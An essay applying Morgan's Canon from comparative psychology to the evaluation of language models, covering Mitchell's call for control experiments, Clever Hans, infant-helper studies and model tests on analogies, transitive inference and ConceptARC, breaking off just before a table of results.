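# Morgan's Canon applied to AI: preferring the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour

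## What Morgan's Canon says and what Mitchell asks of AI research

Morgan's Canon is a rule of method in comparative psychology, the study of the minds and behaviour of non-human animals. Under this rule, a researcher should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what the animal did. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) published it in 1894, and scholars still disagree about how to read it. A similar question now comes up about language models, AI systems trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When such a model solves a logic puzzle, an observer needs evidence to tell whether it reasoned its way to the solution or pieced it together from similar puzzles in its training data.

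Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who works on AI and cognitive science, raised this problem with AI researchers in a keynote on 4 December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argued that researchers should test models the way psychologists test animals and infants.

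### The rule and the dog at the gate

The rule appears on page 53 of the first edition of Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. Morgan wrote that we may not attribute an action to a higher faculty if we can attribute it to "one which stands lower in the psychological scale" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). An example from Morgan's own home illustrates the difference between "higher" and "lower".

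Tony, a fox terrier pup, could reliably get out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan granted that an observer might well suppose that the dog saw clearly what he wanted and how to get it. On that reading, Tony perceives a relation between the latch and the gate and acts on it. Morgan held that reasoning in the strict sense requires perceiving relations, and he counted it among the higher faculties.

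But Morgan knew how the trick had begun. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints his account. After looking out for three or four minutes, Tony happened to put his head under the latch, which was about a foot above the level of the wall, and the latch lifted. He drew his head back and began to look out somewhere else, then saw the gate swinging open and ran out. This first escape required no understanding of latches. To repeat it, Tony only had to connect moving his head at that spot with getting out. This is learning by association, which is lower on Morgan's scale. Morgan thought association could explain all but a small part of what animals do.

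The finished trick looks the same on either account, and Morgan could tell them apart only because he knew how the dog had learned it. People who study a language model are usually like a visitor who sees the dog open the gate long after it has learned how. They can see the finished behaviour but seldom know exactly what the training data contained.

Morgan's caution grew out of a more general worry about how anyone learns of another mind. A person knows only one mind directly and has to interpret all others in its terms. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan compared the psychologist to a thinking chronometer that studies other timepieces but cannot open them. It would explain their moving hands by a mainspring and a balance wheel, since it has those itself, and nothing in its own works would suggest the weights and pendulum of a kitchen clock. This error is now called anthropomorphism,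 which means crediting an animal or a machine with human mental traits without sufficient evidence. Morgan did not conclude that the kitchen clock has nothing inside. When he changed the story and let the chronometer open the other cases, it found the clock so unlike itself that it declined to give a definite opinion. He was similarly undecided about insects, whose mental states he thought might resemble ours or differ markedly.

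Directly after stating the rule, on page 54, Morgan also warned that the simplicity of an explanation is "no necessary criterion of its truth". He noted that the explanation that seems simple is often just the familiar, human one. It is easier to say that Tony knows how the gate works than to trace how an accident grew into a habit. So "lower" cannot have meant "easier to state", and its meaning is still disputed.

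In the second edition (1903), Morgan reworded the rule so that it ranks processes by their place "in the scale of psychological evolution and development". He added that it does not rule out explaining a particular act by a higher process when there is already independent evidence that the animal has that process. If separate experiments had shown that dogs perceive how latches work, for example, a researcher could use that ability to explain how a dog opened a gate. With that addition, the Canon places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the higher process, and independent evidence can meet it.

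### Clever Hans

Morgan could explain Tony's behaviour because he had seen it start. When nobody has seen a behaviour start, researchers need experiments to explain it. Mitchell's main historical example of this involves a horse.

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, and recognise playing cards and composers' music. He answered by tapping a hoof to give a number or pick one of several options. Mitchell, drawing on a history by Samhita and Gross, reports that observers at first suspected a hoax in which the trainer passed Hans the answers, but Hans could still perform when the trainer was away. In 1904 an official German study concluded that his abilities were genuine, and most of the scientists and doctors who considered the case came to believe that animals could think in a human way.

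Sending the trainer away was a control experiment, a test designed so that rival explanations of the same behaviour predict different results. Hans should fail without the trainer if the trainer was passing him answers, but not if Hans was calculating. Hans succeeded, which ruled out cheating by the trainer. The control was sound, but nobody had yet tested whether other questioners were giving the answers away without knowing it.

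The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this, and by 1907 he had worked out what was happening. Two of his controls were decisive. Hans failed when the questioners did not know the answer themselves, though a horse that could add would not need them to know it. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that the horse could neither count nor calculate. Hans watched the questioner's face and stopped tapping when the expression changed. Pfungst could not hide this signal even when he tried.

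Mitchell calls Hans a genius at reading faces, and face-reading of that quality may not be a "lower" ability than simple sums. But Pfungst's explanation had the clear advantage of predicting when the horse would fail.

### Mitchell's argument about benchmarks

AI researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. They often name a benchmark after a general ability such as reasoning, and a high score then passes for evidence of the ability. Mitchell's argument against this runs as follows:

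1. A high benchmark score has several possible causes, and the ability in question is only one of them.
2. People readily read human abilities into a system that writes fluently, so they are apt to settle on that cause without checking the rest.
3. Psychologists who study animals and infants face the same difficulty, and they handle it with control experiments.
4. AI researchers mostly do not run such controls.
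5. Benchmark scores alone therefore do not support the claim that a model reasons or understands.

Several of the other causes concern the training data. The data may have contained the benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination. Even if the exact question is missing, the model may piece an answer together from similar questions and answers, without having the general ability that the test's designers meant to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval.

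A test can also contain shortcuts, which are accidental regularities that let a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. Mitchell gave an example in an interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system had done very well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. As a control, researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, and it could still do the task because something in the wording of the questions correlated with the correct answers. Pfungst's test worked the other way, by removing the cue and finding that performance collapsed. Both results are evidence against the claim that the ability produced the answers.

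Mitchell argues that an exam written for people, such as an IQ test or a medical licensing exam, may measure people reasonably well but still mislead when given to a language model, because it rests on assumptions about the test-taker that do not hold for a system that can memorise and retrieve so much text.

Mitchell uses photographs of a smiling baby, a smiling monkey and a smiling robot to show how human likeness affects our judgement. The baby is probably happy, but the same expression in a monkey signals terror, and the robot smiles because a program classifies a human facial expression and moves some motors in response. Most people see three happy faces before they have thought about it. With chatbots, this tendency is called the Eliza effect, after an early conversational program, and Mitchell stresses that scientists are as prone to it as anyone.

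The claim that AI researchers neglect controls is the least well-supported premise, since it generalises about a large and fast-moving field and Mitchell offers no count of papers. She thinks such neglect is likely because most AI researchers come from computer science, and she told Strogatz that her own department never offered her a course in experimental method. She adds that reviewers at AI conferences tend to dismiss replications as incremental. She acknowledges that one good practice, testing models on varied versions of the same items, is becoming more common.

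The conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* quotes an earlier version from Mitchell, that beating humans on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. The argument does not show that language models cannot reason, and it does not discredit evidence from outside benchmarks. By July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way mathematicians had not really tried. Contamination cannot explain this, because there was no published solution to copy.

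When Strogatz raised the case, Mitchell agreed that the combination was creative, but asked how the model had arrived at it, how many wrong paths it had gone down and how it had recognised the right one. She recalled an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred but could not tell which were good, so a human had to pick out the few interesting ones. Search on a vast scale could also explain the Erdős result, but this has not yet been shown. Unlike Lenat's program, a model that finds a proof has to do some of the sorting itself, and someone would have to show how it does so before calling the process mere search.

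### Six principles, and a case about infants

Mitchell turns the argument into six principles. Researchers should (1) be aware of their own anthropomorphic biases; (2) be sceptical of hypotheses, including their own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the behaviour; (3) vary the test items to see whether success carries over; (4) be curious about the mechanism behind a performance; (5) distinguish a system's ability (its competence) from its performance on a particular test; and (6) analyse failures and welcome negative results. She illustrates several of these with her own experiments on language models. She considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and AI researchers largely ignore it. She illustrates it by following one dispute in infant psychology over seventeen years.

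In a 2007 paper, researchers studied whether infants who cannot yet speak judge others by how they behave. They showed infants, some as young as six months, a puppet play with wooden shapes that had googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle, the helper, pushed the circle to the top from below. In the other a square, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. The infants could then reach for the triangle or the square, and nearly all reached for the helper. The researchers also ran controls to check, for instance, whether infants merely preferred upward to downward motion, and the preference disappeared in these controls. They concluded that infants prefer those who help.

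In 2012 a second group, led by D. Scarf, noticed a difference between the episodes that the controls had missed. The circle bounced up and down briefly after reaching the top of the hill with the helper, but it never bounced in the hinderer episode. The infants may just have liked the bouncing. Both explanations predicted the same choice in the original play, so Scarf and colleagues rebuilt it and changed which episodes included the bounce.

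| Where the circle bounced | Prediction if infants prefer helping | Prediction if infants like bouncing | What infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, with the helper | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, with the hinderer | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both episodes | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The choices followed the bounce, which seems to favour the lower explanation, a liking for a certain movement, over the higher one, a social judgement. In 2015 J. K. Hamlin, the first author of the 2007 paper, replied with further experiments, which indicated that small differences in the new puppet plays might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get anywhere. Infants who missed that goal would not have seen any helping, and would have chosen on some other basis. In 2024 a third group published a repeat of the original study with many more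 infants, in 37 laboratories, and found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer.

Mitchell reads the 2024 result as strong evidence against the original hypothesis, and it is hard to disagree. But the result does not establish the bouncing explanation either, because if infants have no reliable preference for the helper, there is little left to explain.

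The 2007 team did what Mitchell asks of AI researchers and still missed the bounce, because a control excludes only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Mitchell therefore puts great weight on other groups repeating and challenging a result. The time it took to find the bounce points to a practical obstacle for AI research, since developers replace language models within months. Mitchell complains that colleagues dismiss negative findings because AI is improving so fast. Other researchers can still rerun a well-designed control on the next model.

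### Who recommends the Canon by name

Mitchell argues for the practice that Morgan's Canon stands for, though she never names the Canon in her essay. Her version differs in how a researcher should treat competing explanations before anyone has run a test. The Canon rules out the higher explanation when a lower one is sufficient, whereas Mitchell wants the researcher to doubt both and design an experiment to separate them. She also wants researchers to check whether a failed test has hidden a real ability, a precaution the Canon does not include.

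Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) make the explicit recommendation in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that draws lessons for language models from research on animal cognition. Mitchell cites an earlier workshop version, *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*. In the draft they submitted to ICML, Rane and colleagues quote Morgan's 1894 sentence in full and suggest that research on language models would benefit from a similar outlook. They do so while discussing models' failures, which observers may also anthropomorphise by assuming that a familiar human bias caused them.

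Their animal examples show how well a lower process can perform. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees saw a sample, waited briefly, and then picked the matching item from several choices. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time. A person would look for the same item again, but additional controls revealed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules, each for what to choose in one situation. In a 2008 study of pigeons on a similar task, the experimenters changed only the number of items. The birds memorised the answers with a small set of 24, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. The pigeon result makes it hard to give a single verdict on what a species, or a model, can do, because the process behind the correct answers changed even though the task was the same.

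Rane and colleagues propose borrowing the word "functional" from animal research to describe behaviour that nobody has yet tested with adequate controls. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adult has any idea of what the pup knows. Similarly, a language model that passes tests about other people's beliefs would have a "functional theory of mind", a term that makes no claim about the mechanism.

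Rane and colleagues explain the Canon as advice to rely on "the simplest possible explanation", such as instinct or learned association, before turning to reasoning or insight. Many people now understand the rule this way. But Morgan wrote "lower" rather than "simplest", and on the next page he warned against treating simplicity as a test of truth.

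## What "simplest" means and whether the rule is justified

*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (Voudouris, 2026) lists nine main definitions of simplicity from the literature on animal minds and shows that some contradict each other. Four senses matter most here, including one from statistics rather than psychology.

### Four senses of "simpler"

An explanation may be simpler because it appeals to a lower faculty, as association is lower than reasoning on Morgan's scale, or because it involves fewer kinds of mental process. It may also require fewer evolutionary changes, with new abilities having to appear fewer times, or have a shorter description, with the whole process written out in fewer symbols. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) group description length with other measures of how little freedom a theory has to fit whatever data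 turn up, and they separate these measures from the number of parts in a theory. Quantum electrodynamics is complex by number of parts but simple by the other measures, because its predictions are extremely precise.

In the two matching studies that Rane and colleagues describe in *Position*, these senses of "simplest" favour different explanations. The chimpanzees had learned 17 separate habits, though they could have followed a single rule, "choose the item that is the same as the sample". The habits are the lower explanation because they need only association, not an idea of sameness. They also involve just one kind of process, but the rule is much shorter to write down.

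Counting evolutionary changes could also favour the single rule. Humans solve the task with that rule, so one change in a common ancestor could explain why both species succeed. This argument holds only if the habits would have required a new mechanism. If chimpanzees inherited a general ability to form associations, both explanations require the same number of changes.

The table makes the same comparison for the pigeons, which switched from memorising to a general rule when the set was large.

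| Sense of "simpler" | Chimpanzees | Pigeons, small set | Pigeons, large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower faculty | 17 habits | Memorised answers | Memorised answers |
| Fewer kinds of process | 17 habits | Memorised answers | Memorised answers |
| Fewer evolutionary changes | Single rule, or a tie | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Shorter description | Single rule | Depends on how long the rule is | General rule |
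| **What the animals did** | 17 habits | Memorised answers | General rule |

Always choosing the lower explanation would have led to a mistake about the pigeons with the large set, and always choosing the shorter description would have led to one about the chimpanzees. The pigeons' switch makes sense in terms of description length, because a list of answers grows with every new item while a rule stays the same length. But description length can't predict where the switch will come, since the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. "Same as the sample" is short in English because English already has a word for sameness, but a pigeon may have to build that idea from scratch.

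Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers correctly. It may have memorized a great many sums, or it may have learned to add column by column and carry. Memorization is the lower explanation in Morgan's sense, but the procedure is far shorter to describe than a table covering the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. The model could also recall sums that are common in its training data and calculate the rest. To find out, a researcher has to test the model on sums that the training data probably did not contain.

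### The case against a general rule

In 2005, the philosopher Elliott Sober argued against the Canon using the evolutionary sense of simplicity. As Fitzpatrick explains in *Against Morgan's Canon*, when humans and a closely related primate behave alike, a single higher ability in their common ancestor may account for the behaviour of both species. A lower explanation of the primate's behaviour may require two different mechanisms to have evolved independently, in which case a researcher who prefers fewer evolutionary changes should choose the higher explanation.

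This argument also has limits. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Ockham's razor (the general principle of preferring simpler theories) gives the example of empathy. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. That makes it more plausible that chimpanzees feel it too, but not necessarily probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Sober's broader view that simplicity bears on truth only through background assumptions about the particular problem. If he is right, no general preference for simple explanations could be justified, whichever sense of "simple" is used.

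Fitzpatrick wants to drop the Canon altogether. He separates several versions that its supporters often fail to distinguish. Behaviourists turned it into a ban on all mental explanations. At the other extreme, it is only a reminder to students about cases such as Clever Hans. The versions that matter in research lie between these. Under what he calls the Conservative Canon, researchers accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data. Under the Restraining Canon, they only withhold belief in the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower ones. He thinks many people who state the Conservative Canon actually follow the Restraining one.

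Fitzpatrick's main objection to the Conservative Canon is that data which fit two explanations equally well give no reason to accept either, so the researcher could stay neutral. People do over-attribute sophisticated abilities to animals, but a standing preference for lower explanations makes the opposite mistake more likely. Fitzpatrick's example is Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, the bees' behaviour could also be given a lower explanation, that they follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted the scent explanation. That is hard to know, since he could have accepted it provisionally and kept testing its rival.

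The Restraining Canon is harder to fault, but Fitzpatrick argues that its demand to eliminate all lower explanations can never be met, because no experiment excludes every alternative. He also objects that it places the burden of proof only on higher explanations, although psychologists for much of the twentieth century also lacked evidence for their assumption that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour.

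Defenders of the Canon often answer that associative learning is the more likely explanation because it is widespread among animals. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich finds this circular. If researchers attribute behaviour to association whenever it fits the data, association will look widespread partly because of their preference.

In 2008 Fitzpatrick proposed replacing Morgan's Canon with Evidentialism, the principle that researchers should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. That evidence includes background knowledge. Fitzpatrick accepts, for example, that metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states, is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain. So he allows a preference for the lower explanation in particular cases and rejects it only as a blanket policy.

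Halina (2026), in *Morgan's Canon*, is more sympathetic to the rule. She suggests that it can be useful where researchers already know that a species has the simple capacity in question. They should then rule out that capacity as the explanation for the behaviour before inferring something more sophisticated. In practice, this differs little from Evidentialism, except that Fitzpatrick would ask for the same care before anyone accepts the simple explanation.

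### Morgan's own argument

Philosophers have generally considered Morgan's own argument for the Canon fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, even though Sober is one of the Canon's best-known critics. They trace the argument to Morgan's beliefs that any organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

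For the dog at the gate, the argument would be that a dog able to reason could also learn by association. If association is enough to open the gate, reasoning adds nothing to the dog's success, so natural selection would not favour it. The conclusion would be that the dog does not reason.

That conclusion goes further than withholding judgement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a "razor of silence", under which one leaves the higher faculty out of the explanation, from a "razor of denial", under which one holds that it is absent. Probability theory supports only silence. Let A stand for "the dog learns by association" and B for "the dog reasons". A on its own can never be less probable than A and B together. But someone who denies that the dog reasons is claiming A *and not* B, which may be more or less probable than A and B. Voudouris takes this point from the philosopher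 T. Starzak. Morgan's belief about natural selection would fill the gap, because it gives a reason to expect B to be absent. (Whether he always intended denial is disputed. Fitzpatrick finds passages where Morgan defends the lower explanation and others where he only urges restraint.)

Clatterbuck and Sober say their main goal is to place the argument within Morgan's framework, not to defend it or the Canon. The argument's conclusion can follow from its premises even if those premises are doubtful. A faculty that doesn't help a dog open a gate might still be useful elsewhere in its life. The pigeons' general rule has an advantage over memorised answers because it works the first time a new item appears. A single action that association can explain is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no faculty beyond association.

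### How comparative psychologists use the Canon

Much of this criticism rests on assumptions about how scientists use the rule, and until recently few people had asked them. Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed 220 comparative psychologists for *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025). Halina reports that most treat the Canon as a principle of parsimony, meaning a preference for simpler explanations. They do not appear to see it as a line between associative and cognitive processes, though much of the published debate presents it that way. About half said that the Canon, the associative–cognitive distinction or both were useful for designing control experiments. An editorial in the same journal issue, *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), concludes that researchers still value the Canon but apply it more flexibly than in the past.

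The agreement on parsimony may not mean much, because the word can mean many things. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) reported an earlier survey of 210 researchers, in which over 70 per cent thought the Canon important for interpreting experiments. But most of those who defended it in their own words defended an associated principle, such as parsimony or evolutionary relatedness, rather than the Canon itself.

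Voudouris's 2026 paper builds on the rule's use in designing controls. He proposes that researchers should use simplicity to generate hypotheses but not to choose between them. One of his cases concerns scrub jays, which hide food and later go back for it. When they have eaten their fill of one food, they search the places where they hid another. Many researchers took such behaviour as evidence that the birds relive past events. In 2023 Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built two computer models of a food-hiding bird. In one, the bird replays memories of earlier retrievals and compares them with its present situation. In the other, it replays nothing. Each successful retrieval strengthens its preference for hiding food in that place, and each failed one weakens it. Both models accounted for the results of 28 experiments.

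Brea and colleagues found the second model by looking for something simpler than mental time travel. This was a real contribution, because research on the birds' memory had gone on for at least two decades without this model. But its simplicity is no reason to believe it over the first. Voudouris adds that a search for simpler rivals is manageable because most measures of simplicity have a minimum, such as innate behaviour that needs no learning, whereas complexity has no obvious upper limit. Conflicting definitions of simplicity help here, because they will lead researchers to different rivals. Prompting this search seems to be the Canon's most useful role, and in the infant study it might have led someone to the bouncing explanation sooner.

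### What changes with language models

Some of these arguments do not carry over to language models. A model shares no ancestor with humans, so nobody can count evolutionary changes to decide whether it reasons as we do. Morgan's premises about natural selection do not apply to it either.

Developers also train language models on human text, so a model's resemblance to humans is weaker evidence of a shared process than it would be in a chimpanzee, which is a close relative of ours and doesn't learn its behaviour from human writing. A model that writes a human-sounding argument may have picked up the form of such arguments from its training data. The resemblance is still some evidence, because carrying out some of the steps of an argument could be a good way to predict how a person would continue it.

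The idea of a "lower" process is also less clear. Even for animals, Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, finds significant disagreement about how to separate associative from cognitive processes, or whether to separate them at all. Language models are harder still to classify because training adjusts numerical weights to improve predictions, which looks like association whatever the model can do by the end of it. Piecing an answer together from an enormous body of text may also take far more machinery than a short procedure that calculates it, and there is no agreed scale for ranking the two.

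Rane and colleagues consider the objection that language models use too much data and computing power, and depend too heavily on language, to be worth comparing with animals. They reply that animal researchers already study extremely diverse forms of intelligence and have found experimental designs that work across them. The reply is persuasive about experimental design, but it doesn't support assumptions about which processes a model is likely to use.

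Those assumptions have to come from facts about AI systems. Approximate retrieval and shortcuts are reasonable rival explanations because researchers have found AI systems using them. One system, for example, answered questions about diagrams it had not been given. This meets Halina's condition that the simple capacity should already be known to exist. Whether retrieval is "lower" than reasoning does not matter. By the same standard, general procedures would become reasonable explanations too if researchers found models using them.

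### A worked example with odds

The Canon can act as a prior belief, which a researcher holds before seeing a result, or as a demand for a better test. A standard formula from probability theory separates the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a model reasons divided by the probability that it uses a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the model reasons, divided by its probability if the model uses a shortcut. All the numbers below are invented, and the example assumes that reasoning and using a shortcut are the only two possibilities.

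Suppose a model that reasons and one that uses a shortcut each have a 0.9 chance of passing a benchmark. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 for a pass and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 for a fail, so neither result is evidence for one explanation over the other.

Now suppose researchers vary the items so that the shortcut often gives the wrong answer. A reasoner has a 0.85 chance of passing this test, and a shortcut user has a 0.3 chance. A pass multiplies the odds on reasoning by 0.85 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.8. A failure multiplies them by 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.21. The table shows the odds for a sceptic, who starts at 1 to 4, and a neutral observer, who starts at even odds.

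| Evidence | Sceptic's probability of reasoning | Neutral observer's probability of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 50% |
| Passes the benchmark | 20% | 50% |
| Passes the varied test instead | 41% | 74% |
| Fails the varied test instead | 5% | 18% |

The Conservative Canon corresponds to the sceptic's starting point. That starting point needs a justification, such as a record of how often similar systems have used shortcuts, and more benchmarks like the first one won't show whether it was right. A better test has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 instead of 1, and the neutral observer has as much reason to demand one as the sceptic does. Demanding a better test also doesn't require a scale of higher and lower processes. If the model passed two varied, independent tests, the sceptic's odds would rise to about 2 to 1, so good tests can gradually overcome a sceptical prior.

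The hard part is designing a test that a subject relying on a shortcut will usually fail. Rane and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. More items usually cover more area, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. The experimenters therefore controlled the area, but then a monkey could succeed by comparing the sizes of the items, so they had to vary size as well. They ended up with seven sets of pictures, each blocking a different way to succeed without any sense of number.

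## Experiments that tested simpler explanations of model behaviour

The macaque experiments have counterparts in research on language models. Several groups have taken a test that models passed and changed it so that a model relying on a shortcut should fail, while one with the general ability should still pass.

### Letter-string analogies

The longest-running dispute concerns puzzles devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. The psychologists concluded that it could reason by analogy, although nobody had trained it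 to.

A simpler explanation than analogical reasoning is that GPT-3 relied on its training data, which is full of the alphabet in its usual order and may contain similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used their own altered puzzles to challenge the claim that GPT-3 reasons by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested three GPT models and about 260 people.

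They printed a fictional alphabet above each puzzle. One of these alphabets swaps b and u, so it begins a u c d e and ends q r s t b v w x y z.

Suppose the example is a u c d → a u c e, and the solver has to change q r s t in the same way. The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. In this alphabet b follows t, so the answer is q r s b. A solver that falls back on the usual alphabet will answer q r s u. But in Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompt, the letters to change are i j k l, and both alphabets give i j k m, so a correct answer doesn't show which alphabet the solver used. This overlap should be rarer in their harder versions, which shuffle up to 20 letters or replace the letters with symbols.

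Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the usual one, but the models did much worse, especially with symbols. The hardest puzzles were less informative because both people and models did badly on them with every alphabet.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in reply that the failures resulted from language models' poor counting and therefore reveal little about analogy. To find the letter after t in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate t in a list, which they said requires counting. When they let GPT-4 run code, it wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and then did about as well as people.

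That is a real success on unfamiliar puzzles, but the comparison changed two things. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it worked without code, but when it used code it usually wrote out its reasoning too, which could have helped on its own.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) later tested the counting explanation more directly in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They gave five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. The third alphabet was an invented list of symbols that began * @ % ! ^ #.

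| Percentage correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models to name the letters or symbols before and after a given one. Llama was good at this in Latin and Greek but not with the symbols, as the counting explanation predicts. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles still dropped by 22 points. Trouble finding a place in a list may therefore explain Llama's failures but not Claude's.

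Unfamiliar symbols do not always make a test much harder for a model. Lewis and Mitchell also altered another test from the 2023 study, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of numbers. GPT-4 scored 81 per cent on the original grids and 79 per cent when symbols replaced the digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank away from the bottom-right corner, GPT-4's score fell to 48 per cent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had not misread the layout. It may have done better with the blank in the last position because the puzzle then becomes a text to continue, which is what language models learn to do in training.

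All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and except for GPT-4 with code, they mostly answered without first writing out any reasoning. Many newer models write out their reasoning by default, so these scores are a poor guide to what those newer models can do.

### Transitive inference

If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Psychologists call this step transitive inference and have studied it in animals from rats to wasps. In *Position*, Rane and colleagues tested it in GPT-4o. The model answered simple three-item questions perfectly, but it could answer a question about animals' sizes without inference if it had already learned in training which animal is bigger.

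In their first experiment, Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o chains of seven items. The prompt stated only how each item compared with its neighbour, and the model then had to compare every possible pair. They varied the wording between "bigger than" and the sign ">", and they used three kinds of item:

| Items in the chain | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
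| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |

Knowledge of animals can't explain the result for random strings, but it seems to interfere when the prompt contradicts it, since accuracy was lowest for the reversed animals. These results fit a model that can work out an order from the prompt but doesn't keep that order separate from what it learned in training.

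GPT-4o was more accurate when the two items were further apart in the chain, as people, pigeons and macaques are. A solver that worked through the chain one link at a time would need more steps for distant items and should make more mistakes on them. The model may instead be comparing the items' rough positions in the order.

The second experiment copied a method used with animals and removed any mention of size. GPT-4o chose between two words and was told whether it was correct. Seven words formed a hidden order, so that A was correct against B, B against C, and so on down to G. The model learned each pair within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues then tested it on words it had not seen together, such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been correct and G always wrong. GPT-4o scored 40 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce.

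Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no generalisable ability for transitive inference. The second experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to, because feedback on six pairs of words doesn't reveal that the words form an order. A solver could reasonably treat the pairs as six unrelated facts. Passing would not have proved reasoning either, since some models of how animals make these choices use only association, as Rane and colleagues note. The result does show that a solver can succeed when the relation is spelled out and still fail when it has to discover the relation.

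### ConceptARC

Changing a puzzle can show that a model's success is fragile, but not how the model reached its correct answers, so Mitchell's group asked models to state the rule behind each answer.

One experiment used a relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 88 per cent on a set of these puzzles. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. A simpler explanation is that o3 had found patterns that happened to fit the examples, without using the general concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

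In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a relatively easy set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In the text version, the models received each grid as an array of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. That rule fits the examples and gives the right answer on the test, though it doesn't use the colours' positions. Another puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, settle ties by colour digit, and remove the first two. This rule also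 fitted the examples, but it produced the wrong grid on the test.

The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. The table covers only correct answers, with the models working from text and able to run code.

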